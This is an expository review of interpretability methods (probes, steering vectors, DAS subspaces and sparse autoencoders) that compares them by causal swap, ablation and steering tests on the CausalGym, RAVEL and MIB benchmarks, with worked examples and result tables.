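# Comparing probes, steering directions, subspaces and sparse autoencoders by the same causal tests

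## Probes, steering directions, subspaces and sparse features, and how an intervention tests them

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer of the model produces a list of numbers, which later layers use to compute the next token. We call this list a hidden vector and each number in it a coordinate. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a hidden vector has 4,096 coordinates. Many papers call a coordinate a neuron, although that word better fits the hidden units inside the model's MLP layers, the feed-forward blocks that alternate with attention. A site is the layer and token position at which someone reads or changes a hidden vector.

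The site matters because information in these models flows only forward through the text. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The hidden vectors at "bar" are identical because the words that settle its meaning come later.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's hidden vectors represent, such as whether a model adding 17 and 25 represents the carried 1. They have four main kinds of tool for this. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property from hidden vectors. A steering direction is a vector that researchers add to hidden vectors to shift the model's behaviour in a particular way. A subspace is the set of all linear combinations of a few directions in the space of hidden vectors. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network that reconstructs each hidden vector from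 a few entries in a large dictionary.

People judge a probe by its accuracy on new examples, and a steering direction by the text the model writes under its influence. They judge a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by how closely it reconstructs the hidden vector, how few features it needs and whether people can interpret those features. A probe's accuracy and an SAE's reconstruction error are not on a common scale.

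A causal test might provide a common basis for comparing these methods. Researchers change the representation that a method found, run the rest of the model, and measure how the output changes. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) requires that any causal claim about an SAE feature be supported by intervening on the feature and measuring the change. Can one such test rank representations found in such different ways?

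### Four ways to find a representation

To build a linear probe, a researcher records the hidden vector h at one site for many texts, labels each text with the property of interest, and fits weights w and a bias so that w·h + bias predicts the label. Fitting the probe does not involve running the rest of the model, so a successful probe does not guarantee that the property plays any causal role in the model's behaviour (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023, *Causal Abstraction*).

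A mean-difference direction uses the same labels but needs no fitting, since it is the average hidden vector for examples with the property minus the average for examples without it. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), who built the steering toolkit EasySteer, call a steering method analysis-based if it computes a vector from recorded hidden vectors, as this one does. Learning-based methods instead train the vector, or a more elaborate function, on examples of the output the researcher wants, and leave the model's weights frozen.

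Subspaces can also be found with or without supervision. Principal component analysis finds the orthogonal directions along which hidden vectors vary most. It needs no labels, but it doesn't show what a component means. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a supervised method, distributed alignment search (DAS). The researcher first writes a high-level causal model, a small explicit algorithm that might describe what the network does. DAS then takes two inputs, a base and a source, and rotates both of their hidden vectors with the same orthogonal matrix. It copies a few of the rotated entries from the source into the base, rotates back and runs the remaining layers. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation until the network's output matches what the algorithm predicts for that swap.

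A tiny network from the DAS paper shows why the method rotates the hidden coordinates before swapping them. The network computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its two hidden coordinates are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" when their sum exceeds 1.8. The coordinates are −0.34 and 0.94 on the input (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 on (1, 1). Copying the 0.60 into the run on (0, 1) gives a sum of 1.54, so the answer stays "false". It would have changed to "true" if the first coordinate held the first input. When the coordinates are rotated back by 20 degrees before swapping, every swap gives the predicted answer. The network therefore does hold the first input separately, along a direction that matches neither coordinate.

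In plain DAS, the researcher sets the size of the subspace by trial and error. A later version, Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns the size by giving each rotated entry a weight between 0 and 1.

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns a hidden vector h into a much longer list z of feature activities, most of them zero, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation ĥ:

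z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = D z + b

Here σ is a function that sets small or negative values to zero, and each column d_j of D is the decoder direction of feature j. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty on active features. In *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark on facts about entities such as cities, the SAE has 16,384 features for hidden vectors of 4,096 coordinates. Training an SAE requires no labels, but its features are unnamed, and identifying the ones that relate to a given property does require labels. *RAVEL* identifies them with a sparse linear classifier trained on labelled examples, while Jørgensen and Hansen match features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts.

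Matching features to labels in this way is still only observational. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) warns that a feature with a higher observational score does not necessarily have a larger effect when someone changes it.

| Method | What the fitting aims at | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Predicting a property | The property, for each text | Reading weights |
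| Mean-difference direction | Nothing; it is a subtraction | The property, for each text | One vector |
| Learned steering direction | The model's output | Examples of wanted output, or preferences | One vector |
| Principal components | Variance | None | Orthogonal directions |
| DAS | The model's output after a swap | Input pairs with predicted answers | A subspace |
| SAE | Rebuilding h from few features | None, until someone selects features | Encoder and decoder |

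Only two methods in the table use the model's output as a target. One of them, DAS, trains on the same quantity that a swap test later measures, which gives it an advantage that any comparison must account for.

### A common form, and where it pinches

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), describes several of these methods using the same three parts: a featurizer F that maps a hidden vector h to a list of features, an inverse F⁻¹ that maps the list back, and a set of indices that marks the features the researcher proposes to change. For each method, the researcher intervenes by computing F(h), altering the marked features, applying F⁻¹, and letting the model continue.

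The simplest featurizer is the identity, which leaves the hidden vector unchanged. The marked set can be all of the coordinates or only some. To choose a subset, the benchmark uses masking, which gives each feature an on-off switch and tunes the switches on labelled pairs until swapping the chosen features produces the predicted answers. For principal components, F is multiplication by an orthogonal matrix, and masking selects among the components. For DAS, F is the learned rotation, and the marked entries make up the subspace, with no further selection. The inverse of an orthogonal matrix is its transpose, so converting to features and back loses no information.

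A probe has no such inverse, because it maps thousands of coordinates to one number, and many different hidden vectors give the same number. *Causal Abstraction* proposes taking the directions that the probe's weights respond to, adding enough perpendicular directions to fill the space, and using the resulting rotation as F. The first few features should then encode the property. The same method works for a steering direction scaled to length one.

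The repair makes the map invertible, but it also decides something that the probe's training left open. The weights give a way to read the property. Writing it back needs a direction too, and the rotation simply assumes that this is the same one. Neuroscientists met the problem earlier, in brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish the filter w, which extracts a signal from the data, from the pattern a, which is the mark that the signal leaves on the data. When there are fewer filters than measurement channels, the filters have no inverse, and the usual substitute (the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse) does not give the pattern. For a single filter, the pattern is

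a = Σw / Var(w·h)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. Filter and pattern line up if the channels are uncorrelated and vary equally, which real recordings hardly ever do. There is little reason to expect it of hidden vectors either. For a two-class problem with the same noise in both classes, the pattern is, up to scale, the difference of the two class means. This gives the mean-difference direction a justification that the probe's weights lack, at least as something to write with.

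An SAE's encoder reads features and its decoder writes them, each with its own weights. Jørgensen and Hansen treat the decoder direction as the feature, citing Haufe and colleagues as a reason not to trust the encoder's weights to be clean. But the decoder does not exactly invert the encoder. *RAVEL* notes that an SAE is invertible only if its reconstruction error is zero, which never happens in practice. Replacing the activation h with its reconstruction ĥ therefore changes the model's behaviour even before any feature is edited.

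The remedy is to keep the error. Let e = h − ĥ be the part that the SAE failed to rebuild, and let z' be the feature list after the edit. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the edit as

h' = b + D z' + e = h + D(z' − z)

With no edit, z' equals z and the hidden vector is unchanged, so any change in the output after an edit is due to the feature change. However, if part of a variable is in e, the edit leaves that part at its old value, and a swap transfers only some of the variable. Also, running the encoder on the edited vector h' may not return z', because decoder directions overlap and the encoder is not an exact inverse of the decoder.

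### Removing, swapping and adding

Let R be a matrix whose rows are perpendicular unit vectors, and let P = RᵀR be the projection onto the subspace they span. Multiplying a hidden vector by P keeps the part inside the subspace, and multiplying it by I − P keeps the rest.

Removing, or ablation, deletes the part inside:

h' = (I − P) h

For SAE feature j, the same operation is h' = h − z_j d_j. Some researchers replace the deleted part with an average value or random noise. Removal tests whether the model needs the information. *Causal Abstraction* notes that an ablation study can determine whether a model uses a concept without characterising how. A null result is even harder to interpret because, as Lamsiyah and colleagues observe, a model with redundant pathways can lose a feature it uses and show no change.

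Swapping, or an interchange intervention, replaces the part inside with the same part from another input:

h' = P h_source + (I − P) h_base

*ReFT* (2024), a paper on adapting models by editing their hidden vectors, gives the equivalent formula h_base + Rᵀ(R h_source − R h_base). For an SAE, z' takes the values of the selected features from the source and all other values from the base, and the intervention keeps the base's reconstruction error.

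A swap can test a specific prediction. In the addition example from *MIB*, the base input is 17 + 25 and the source input is 30 + 47. A high-level causal model that adds digit by digit has a variable for the carry digit, which is 1 in the base and 0 in the source. Setting it to 0 in the base changes the algorithm's answer from 42 to 32. If certain features of the network hold this variable, then replacing their values in the base run with those from the source run should make the network answer 32 as well. Interchange accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer. The swap therefore tests whether the features carry the variable's value and play its role in the algorithm, which is a stronger test than whether the model depends on them.

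A subspace can reach 100% interchange accuracy without encoding the intended variable itself. Geiger, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. DAS found a subspace for the relation between the two words (a dog is a mammal) with 100% interchange accuracy. On closer analysis, the subspace split into two parts, one for the identity of each word. It contained the information needed to work out the relation but did not encode the relation itself. In a second network, which compared two pairs of symbols for equality, DAS also reached 100%, but the equality variables did not split into the individual symbols.

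Adding pushes every hidden vector the same way:

h' = h + αv

Here v is the steering direction and α the strength. Jørgensen and Hansen use a similar method for SAEs. They clamp a feature's activation z_j to a fixed value α and keep the reconstruction error. This gives h' = h + (α − z_j) d_j, so the size of the change depends on how active the feature already was. They try values of α from 100 to 575 and choose one for each feature. These values can't be compared across dictionaries, because doubling a decoder direction and halving the feature's activation gives the same reconstruction. *ReFT* falls between adding and swapping. It overwrites the part of h inside a subspace, as a swap does, but the new values come from a trained function instead of a source input.

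Adding a direction to the activations tests whether it gives control over the model's behaviour. Control is a weaker finding than a successful swap because, according to *Causal Abstraction*, a successful swapping analysis implies some ability to control the model, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose that one coordinate is zero on every input but would raise the output if it were positive. Adding to this coordinate steers the model very well. Swapping it does nothing, because its value is the same in the base and source, and the model never used it to tell inputs apart. It is not rare for steering to push activations outside the space they normally occupy. In the tests of *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, the median share of the average steering edit that lay outside the span of the observed activations was nearly one.

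Any of the three interventions may change the output simply because the perturbation is large. The random control checks for this by repeating the intervention with a random direction, subspace or feature of matching size.

### A worked example with two coordinates

Haufe and colleagues describe a recording with two channels. The first contains a brain signal plus a heartbeat, and the second contains only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first to cancel the heartbeat, so it gives both channels equally large weights even though the second contains no brain signal. In another of their examples, the channel without signal gets twice the weight of the channel with signal, and cancelling noise this way raises the correlation with the label from 0.83 to 0.92.

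The same structure fits into a hidden vector with two coordinates. Let c be +1 or −1, equally often, let n be independent noise, and let

h1 = c + n, h2 = n

If the rest of the model computes h1 + h2, its output is c + 2n. The probe with weights (1, −1) recovers c exactly on every input, because h1 − h2 = c. But adding the vector (1, −1) to the hidden vector changes the output by 1 − 1 = 0. The mean difference is (2, 0), because the noise averages out, and adding it changes the output by 2, the same as changing c from −1 to +1. The formula for the pattern gives Σw = (1, 0), which points in the same direction as the mean difference.

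The base input has c = −1 and n = 2, so its hidden vector is (1, 2) and the output is 3. The source input has c = +1 and n = 5, so its hidden vector is (6, 5) and the output is 11. An ideal swap would give the base input the source's value of c and leave n unchanged, producing the hidden vector (3, 2) and output 5. An ideal removal would set the base input's c to zero, producing (2, 2) and output 4.

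| Direction | Output after removing | Output after swapping | Output after adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal change to c alone | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Probe, (1, −1) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean difference, (2, 0) | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Probe to read, mean difference to write | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The probe fails all three tests. Its swap moves the base from (1, 2) to (2, 1). This changes the probe's value for c from −1 to +1, as intended, and leaves the sum at 3.

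The mean difference passes the test when the intervention adds it, but fails when the intervention swaps along it. The swap replaces the first coordinate with the source's 6, which includes the source's noise, and produces (6, 2), with output 8. No input produces this vector, because c would have to be 4. A researcher who ranked the two directions by adding would find the mean difference flawless, but ranking them by interchange accuracy would show that neither gives the right output.

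The last row of the table uses both. It measures c with the probe in the source and in the base, and writes the gap along (1, 0):

h' = (1, 2) + (1, 0) × (1 − (−1)) = (3, 2)

In the common form this is the featurizer F(h) = (h1 − h2, h2), whose two features are c and n. It is invertible, but it is not a rotation, and that puts it out of reach of standard DAS. With a single direction u = (u1, u2) of length one, a swap changes the output by

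(u1 + u2) × (u1 Δc + (u1 + u2) Δn)

where Δc and Δn are the source's values minus the base's. The noise drops out only if u1 + u2 = 0, and then the whole change is zero. A two-dimensional subspace is no help, because here it is the entire hidden vector and the swap returns the source's 11. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS more generally, with a learnable invertible map into one subspace per variable and one for everything left over, and F would qualify under that description. An SAE could also hold the right pair, since it reads and writes with separate weights. Whether training would find the pair depends on whether c and n are sparse enough for the penalty to favour it, and nothing in the SAE's loss refers to h1 + h2.

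How well the mean difference scores also depends on the choice of input pairs. Its swap overshoots by 3, the difference between the two noise values, 5 and 2. If base and source had shared the same n, the swap would have given the right output. The mean difference would therefore score 100% on a test set where the inputs in each pair differ only in c, while the probe would still fail on every pair.

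## Grammar and city facts in CausalGym and RAVEL

Two benchmarks released in February 2024, CausalGym and RAVEL, compared several of these methods on the same swap test. CausalGym covers grammar in small models, and RAVEL covers facts about cities, people and things in Llama 2. The models are now old and the scores are mostly of historical interest, but later benchmarks still build on both designs.

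### Sentences that differ in one feature

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) builds its test from pairs such as "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators". The first should continue with "is" and the second with "are". Only the number of the subject differs, and "senators" is a distractor in both. In the two-coordinate example, swapping along the mean difference gave the right output when base and source shared noise, and CausalGym's pairs are close to that case. If hidden vectors behaved like those in the example, the mean difference should do well on these pairs and the probe should fail.

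CausalGym takes its sentences from SyntaxGym, an older collection of grammar tests for language models. Each SyntaxGym suite has fewer than 50 items, which is too few for training, and some of the sentences are deliberately ungrammatical. Arora and colleagues kept the grammatical versions, split them into slots, and recombined the slots into as many new pairs as they needed. This gave 28 tasks, and they added one on gender ("John walked because he"). Some tasks test agreement, while others test words like "any", which need a negation earlier in the sentence, or long-distance dependencies, such as the gap that "what" leaves at the end of "I know what the uncle grabbed".

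Arora and colleagues report results for nine models from the Pythia family, all trained on the same data in the same order. The models range from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their average accuracy on the tasks rises with size from 62% to 89%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Every method has to supply a single direction a, and the test swaps only the part of the hidden vector that lies along it.

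The comparison covers seven methods. DAS, the linear probe, the mean difference and linear discriminant analysis (LDA) use labels. LDA multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix. Two methods don't use labels. Principal component analysis supplies its first component, and k-means clustering sorts the hidden vectors into two groups and uses the line between their centres. The seventh method, a random vector, is the control. Each method is trained on 400 examples per task and tested on 100 new ones.

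The score is a log odds ratio. Let y_b be the right next word for the base sentence and y_s the right one for the source. With p for the model's probabilities on the base sentence before the swap, and p' for those after it, the score is

log [ p(y_b) / p(y_s) × p'(y_s) / p'(y_b) ]

If the model prefers "is" to "are" by 9 to 1 before the swap, and "are" to "is" by 3 to 1 after it, the score is log(9 × 3), or about 3.3 in natural logarithms. A swap with no effect scores 0, and there is no upper limit. Arora and colleagues compute the score at several positions in the sentence, take the best position in each layer, and average over the layers, so a method needs a working direction in every layer to do well.

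### The ranking before and after the control

DAS had the highest raw score at every model size, with the probe second and the mean difference third. But DAS is the only method that trains on the model's output, and it might be good at forcing outputs that have nothing to do with what the model represents. To measure this, Arora and colleagues adapted an idea from Hewitt and Liang (2019), who compared a probe's accuracy on real labels with its accuracy on arbitrary ones. CausalGym keeps the sentences but replaces the two answers with "dog" and "give", so in the gender task "he" becomes "dog" and "she" becomes "give". No rule of English links the name John to the word "dog", so any success on this control task comes from the method. CausalGym subtracts the control score from the real score at each site, then combines the differences over positions and layers as before.

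These are the averages over all 29 tasks for the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters:

| Direction | Log odds ratio | After subtracting the control |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Mean difference | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| k-means | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| First principal component | 2.07 | 1.78 |
| LDA | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Random | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Swap of the whole hidden vector | 4.23 | 4.29 |

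DAS loses more than two thirds of its score and falls behind the probe. The same happens in every model from 160 million parameters up. From 1.4 billion up, the mean difference also scores higher than DAS. In the largest model, the probe scores 3.79, the mean difference 2.85 and DAS 2.48. DAS stays first only in the three smallest models, and at 70 million parameters it leads by just 2.87 to 2.86.

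The last row of the table gives another reason to distrust the raw scores. Swapping the whole hidden vector gives the base run everything the source run held at that site. DAS changes only one direction but moves the output more than twice as far, so it must be pushing the model further than the source sentence would have. The clearest case is a task in the 14-million-parameter model, where "No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has" should continue with "ever" rather than "never". The model gets this right 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The probe and the whole-vector swap both score 0.10, as expected if there is hardly anything to find. DAS scores 5.50, and still scores 1.13 after the control. DAS also found sizeable effects in an untrained Pythia model with random weights.

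However, the control doesn't show that the probe found a better representation. A probe learns only which sentences belong together, and renaming the two classes leaves its direction unchanged. So a probe can't invent a mapping, which is the failure the control can detect in DAS.

The control words are not neutral either. In one task the model must continue "What the young man did was" with a verb like "make", and "What the young man ate was" with "for". In the 1-billion-parameter model, the probe's score on this task rises from 5.59 to 11.38 once the control is subtracted. That can only happen if the swap moved the control words, "dog" and "give", the wrong way, probably because "give" is a verb and fits well after "did was". This task and a longer version of it add a good deal to the probe's lead over DAS. Without them the probe would still lead, with an average of about 3.9 against 3.3,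 but the size of its reported lead means little.

LDA's result is relevant to the difference between reading and writing a property. LDA and the mean difference start from the same two averages, but LDA then corrects for correlated noise, as a good filter in the sense of Haufe and colleagues should. After this correction, it has almost no effect on the model. Some of that may be sampling error, since 400 sentences built from templates are little data for estimating a covariance matrix. Still, we would expect this result from the two-coordinate example.

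The ordinary probe seems to contradict the example, because it beats the mean difference. This may be because Arora and colleagues penalised large squared weights when tuning it, and a strong penalty of this kind pulls a probe's direction towards the mean difference. On the 70-million-parameter model, a probe without the penalty scored 1.72 and the best penalised one 2.70. On the 14-million-parameter model, the probe with the heaviest penalty scored 1.05, almost the same as the mean difference at 1.04. Arora and colleagues leave open why the penalty helps. The pull towards the mean difference explains part of it, but not why the best probes lie somewhere between the unpenalised probe and the mean difference.

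The effects found with DAS and the probe differ in size but mostly occur in the same places. In sentences like "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", both methods locate the negation at "that" in the early layers, at the auxiliary verb in the middle layers, and at the main verb in the later layers.

Arora and colleagues did not test any SAEs, though a single SAE feature would have fitted the format, with its decoder direction as *a*. They left subspaces of more than one dimension to future work. CausalGym also does not penalize side effects. The two sentences in a pair differ in one feature, so a direction's score does not drop if it carries ten other features as well.

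### Moving Paris to Asia

Side effects count for half the score in *RAVEL*. The benchmark has five types of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each type has several attributes, which for cities are country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. The tests on Llama 2 use 800 cities selected so that the model answers 97% of the questions about them correctly. The entities of the other types are selected similarly.

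To test a set of continent features, a researcher runs the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and records the hidden vector at the last token of "Tokyo" in one layer (layer 16 of 32 for the published city scores). The researcher then runs "Paris is in the continent of" and, at the same layer, sets the continent features at "Paris" to the values they had for Tokyo. The model should answer "Asia". The sentence about Tokyo never mentions a continent, so the features have to hold information that the model retrieves whenever it reads the city's name.

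The next test repeats the swap with the prompt "People in Paris speak". The model should still answer "French". If it answers "Japanese", the continent features also encode the language.

The two halves of the score follow from this. For an attribute A:

Cause(A) = share of swaps after which a question about A gets the source's value

Isolation(A) = share of swaps after which a question about another attribute keeps the base's value, averaged over the other attributes

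Disentangle(A) = ½ [Cause(A) + Isolation(A)]

Scores in the forties on this average are no evidence that a method has separated one attribute from another. An intervention that does nothing scores about 48, because its cause score is near 0 and its isolation score is close to the model's ordinary accuracy, which is about 95% over the five types. It scores a little more where base and source happen to share a value. Replacing the whole hidden vector scores 40.5, because it changes every attribute at once.

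### What the methods scored

*RAVEL* tests generalisation in two ways. The first test trains the method on half of the entities and evaluates it on new ones. The second trains it on half of the question wordings and evaluates it on new wordings about the same entities. The table gives the average score over all five entity types for both tests, and the two halves of the score for new cities.

| Method | Labels it uses | New entities | New wordings | New cities: cause | New cities: isolation |
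|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | Attribute, to select components | 39.5 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 35.2 |
| SAE | Attribute, to select features | 48.6 | 46.8 | 23.7 | 81.9 |
| Adversarial probe | Attribute | 48.8 | 50.9 | 46.2 | 51.6 |
| Masking on coordinates | Answers after a swap | 52.2 | 49.8 | 61.0 | 52.6 |
| DAS | Answers after a swap | 56.5 | 57.3 | 73.0 | 51.3 |
| Multi-task masking | Answers after a swap, for all attributes | 53.7 | 53.9 | 59.9 | 63.8 |
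| Multi-task DAS | Answers after a swap, for all attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 | 57.1 | 89.8 |

The adversarial probe trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute while searching for a subspace whose removal makes the classifier fail. The swap then uses that subspace. The method finds where the attribute is readable, which turns out to be a poor guide to what a swap will do. On new cities, an ordinary linear probe at layer 7 named the continent correctly 96% of the time, but swapping the adversarial probe's subspace at layer 16 changed the continent in only 21% of cases. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the layers differ, but the gap is large.

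Ordinary DAS and masking train only on the cause half of the score. The multi-task versions, which *RAVEL* introduced, also train on the isolation half by adding a loss for every other attribute that the swap disturbs. On new cities, this raises DAS's isolation score from 51.3 to 89.8 but lowers its cause score by about 16 points. Overall, methods rank higher the more closely their training resembles the test.

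In *HyperDAS*, a later supervised method, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to read a description of the attribute, such as "the country of a city", and pick both the token position and the subspace. They report the best RAVEL result on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, but warn that a method this powerful may put new information into the model instead of finding what is already there. The same worry motivated CausalGym's control.

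None of the five supervised methods disentangled country from language, or latitude from longitude. With ordinary DAS, swapping the continent subspace also changed the time zone 62% of the time, partly because time zone names such as "Asia/Shanghai" begin with the continent.

Other failures may come from the model itself. The isolation rule requires that changing Paris's country to Japan leave its continent as Europe. If a model works out the continent from the country, no choice of features at that site will satisfy the rule, and a low score then describes the model correctly. *RAVEL* acknowledges that a perfect score on both halves of the test may therefore be impossible.

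The average can also hide a very low score in either cause or isolation. For the past tense of verbs not seen in training, ordinary DAS scored 92.0 in cause and 11.9 in isolation. Multi-task DAS scored 1.2 and 88.4, so it had learned to make almost no change to the model's output. Scoring well on both is hard because "expanded" and "expands" both depend on which verb the model has identified, so a swap that changes one form will usually change the other.

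The SAE scored 48.6, about the same as an intervention that does nothing. In the city results, the features selected for language had a cause score of 5.0 and an isolation score of 91.8, while those selected for country had a cause score of 70.0 and an isolation score of 40.4. The selected features therefore either had too little effect to change the answer or changed much else along with it.

This result depends on both the SAE's features and how *RAVEL* trained and used them. *RAVEL* trained the SAE on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences per entity type, and one pass through them took about 100 seconds. It selected features with a classifier, without testing the effects of swapping them, and the SAE's reconstruction error also affects the result. *RAVEL* selected principal components in the same way. They usually did best with the largest number of components, which makes the swap similar to replacing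 the whole hidden vector, and they scored about the same as that full replacement.

### Four public SAEs on GPT-2 small

A fairer test of SAEs would use better dictionaries and select features by the effect of swapping them. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) did both in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*. They took four SAEs that others had released for GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, and tested whether some features represent a city's country and others its continent.

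One SAE, from OpenAI, keeps only the k most active features. Another, by Joseph Bloom, is a standard SAE. The other two, from Apollo Research, were trained with an added penalty for reconstructions that change the model's output. One of these was also trained to preserve the hidden vectors in later layers.

Chaudhary and Geiger learned a mask for each dictionary to select which features to swap. They also learned a mask over the model's own coordinates as a baseline, and trained DAS, which learned the rotation and the mask together, as an upper reference. They trained the masks and the rotation on questions about both attributes, so isolation was part of the objective for every method.

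GPT-2 small answers few geography questions correctly, so Chaudhary and Geiger put five worked examples in front of each question and kept only the cities whose country and continent the model got right. They also dropped cities with names longer than one token. That left 40 cities, which make 1,600 pairs for each of the two attributes. They used 70% of the pairs for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.

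The table gives the average of cause and isolation, in percent, at the two layers they report in detail:

| Features | Layer 1, changing country | Layer 1, changing continent | Layer 5, changing country | Layer 5, changing continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| DAS | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| Two Apollo SAEs | 54 and 59 | 52 and 57 | 44 and 44 | 39 and 40 |

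Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that the OpenAI SAE performs as well as the coordinates, that the other three SAEs perform worse, and that none of the four performs nearly as well as DAS.

The baseline may do little better than swapping every coordinate or none. Whichever attribute was the target, it answered at least 96% of the country questions correctly and fewer than half of the continent questions. At layer 1 the mask swapped 89% of the coordinates to change the country and 12% to change the continent. Swapping every coordinate would change the country correctly, and swapping none would preserve it, but either way the continent answer would be right only if the two cities shared a continent. If somewhat under half of the pairs do, both strategies score about 72. In that case the OpenAI SAE, whose answers follow the same pattern, has tied with a baseline that barely separates country from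 continent.

Three SAEs did worse than that, and at layer 1 reconstruction damage is one likely cause. Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the hidden vector with its reconstruction, without making a swap, and checked how many answers the model kept. It kept 95% with the OpenAI SAE. With Bloom's, it kept 56% for countries and 47% for continents, and with one of the Apollo SAEs, it kept 1% for countries and none for continents. The Apollo result is puzzling because swaps in the same SAE at the same layer gave the right country 86% of the time. That is hard to explain unless the swaps added the reconstruction error back and the check did not. At layer 5 the damage was smaller. The model kept more than 80% of its country answers with each Apollo SAE, but both SAEs still scored only 44, so the features or the masks must be partly responsible.

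The DAS result matters most for the argument, because Chaudhary and Geiger infer from it that separate linear subspaces for country and continent must exist, and that an SAE whose features spanned them could do as well as DAS. But they split the pairs at random, and the same 40 cities appear in training and testing. They chose this split to give the SAEs the best chance, but it probably helps DAS more, since a rotation of GPT-2 small's 768 coordinates has almost 295,000 free parameters and each attribute had 1,120 training pairs. DAS could have learned something about these cities that would fail on others. On *RAVEL*'s unseen cities, in a much larger model, even multi-task DAS averaged 73. Chaudhary and Geiger didn't test on held-out cities or use a control with arbitrary answers like the one in CausalGym, either of which would help show whether DAS had learned something specific to the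 40 cities.

So the experiment shows only that, in four dictionaries for GPT-2 small, masking found no set of features that separated country from continent better than coordinates did. The cause could be the dictionaries' size, their training text, the sparsity objective or the search for a mask, and the experiment does not distinguish between these. It also did not test other attributes or more capable models. Mueller and colleagues later tested country, continent and language on newer Gemma and Llama models.

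A good score would not have settled the question in favour of SAEs either. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, adopted the RAVEL task with a trained mask, much as Chaudhary and Geiger had used it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) then reported equivalent RAVEL scores for ordinary SAEs and versions with some parts frozen at their random starting values. With random decoder directions, the score was still between 0.57 and 0.62. Training a mask over thousands of directions may produce a usable combination even if SAE training never shaped those directions, so a good score can't show that the SAE learned the model's own features.

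## The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

CausalGym tested grammar, and RAVEL tested facts about entities. MIB, which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, runs the same kind of swap on several kinds of variable, uses newer models and has a public leaderboard. It has two tracks: one for circuits, the components and connections a model uses for a task, and a causal variable track, which compares featurizers. The variables in the causal variable track include the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, the carried digit in an addition, and a city's country, continent and language. The models for these tasks are Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (half a billion).

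### What an entrant submits

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the entry procedure used in an open competition on the benchmark. For each causal variable, an entrant uploads a trained featurizer F, its inverse F⁻¹, and the indices of the features that hold the variable. An entrant can also upload a script that picks the token position for each input, because the position of the correct option's letter varies from question to question. MIB supplies the high-level causal model, so entrants compete to find where and how the network stores variables that are already defined.

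MIB also fixes which source inputs are paired with each base input, because a method's score can depend heavily on the pairing, as in the two-coordinate example. MIB calls these source inputs counterfactual inputs.

Entrants train on one part of the data, tune on another, and can check their work on a public test set. A second test set is private, so they can't download it and must upload an entry to be scored on it. The addition task has 34,400 training examples and 1,000 in each test set. The simpler of the two multiple-choice tasks has only 110 training examples and 50 in each test set.

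The score is interchange accuracy. For a set D of pairs (b, s), a variable X in the algorithm H, and features Π in the network N,

accuracy = (1/|D|) Σ [ N(b; Π ← s) = H(b; X ← s) ]

Here H(b; X ← s) is the algorithm's answer on the base b when X takes the value it has on the source s, and N(b; Π ← s) is the network's answer on b when the features take their values from s. The bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Mueller and colleagues discard every pair in which the model gets the base or the source wrong, so the score describes how the model works when it succeeds. Isolation, which RAVEL scored separately, counts here only through pairs whose correct answer stays the same after the swap.

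### Two swaps worked through

In the addition example from earlier, the base is 17 + 25 = 42 and the source is 30 + 47 = 77. If the base's carry of 1 is replaced with the source's carry of 0, the ones digit stays 2 and the tens digit drops to 3, so the algorithm answers 32.

The benchmark makes the matching swap in the network on the features the entrant marked as the carry. An answer of 32 is a success. If the model still answers 42, swapping the features had no effect. An answer of 77 means the features encoded the source's whole answer, and 72 would suggest they encoded the tens digit of the answer rather than the carry.

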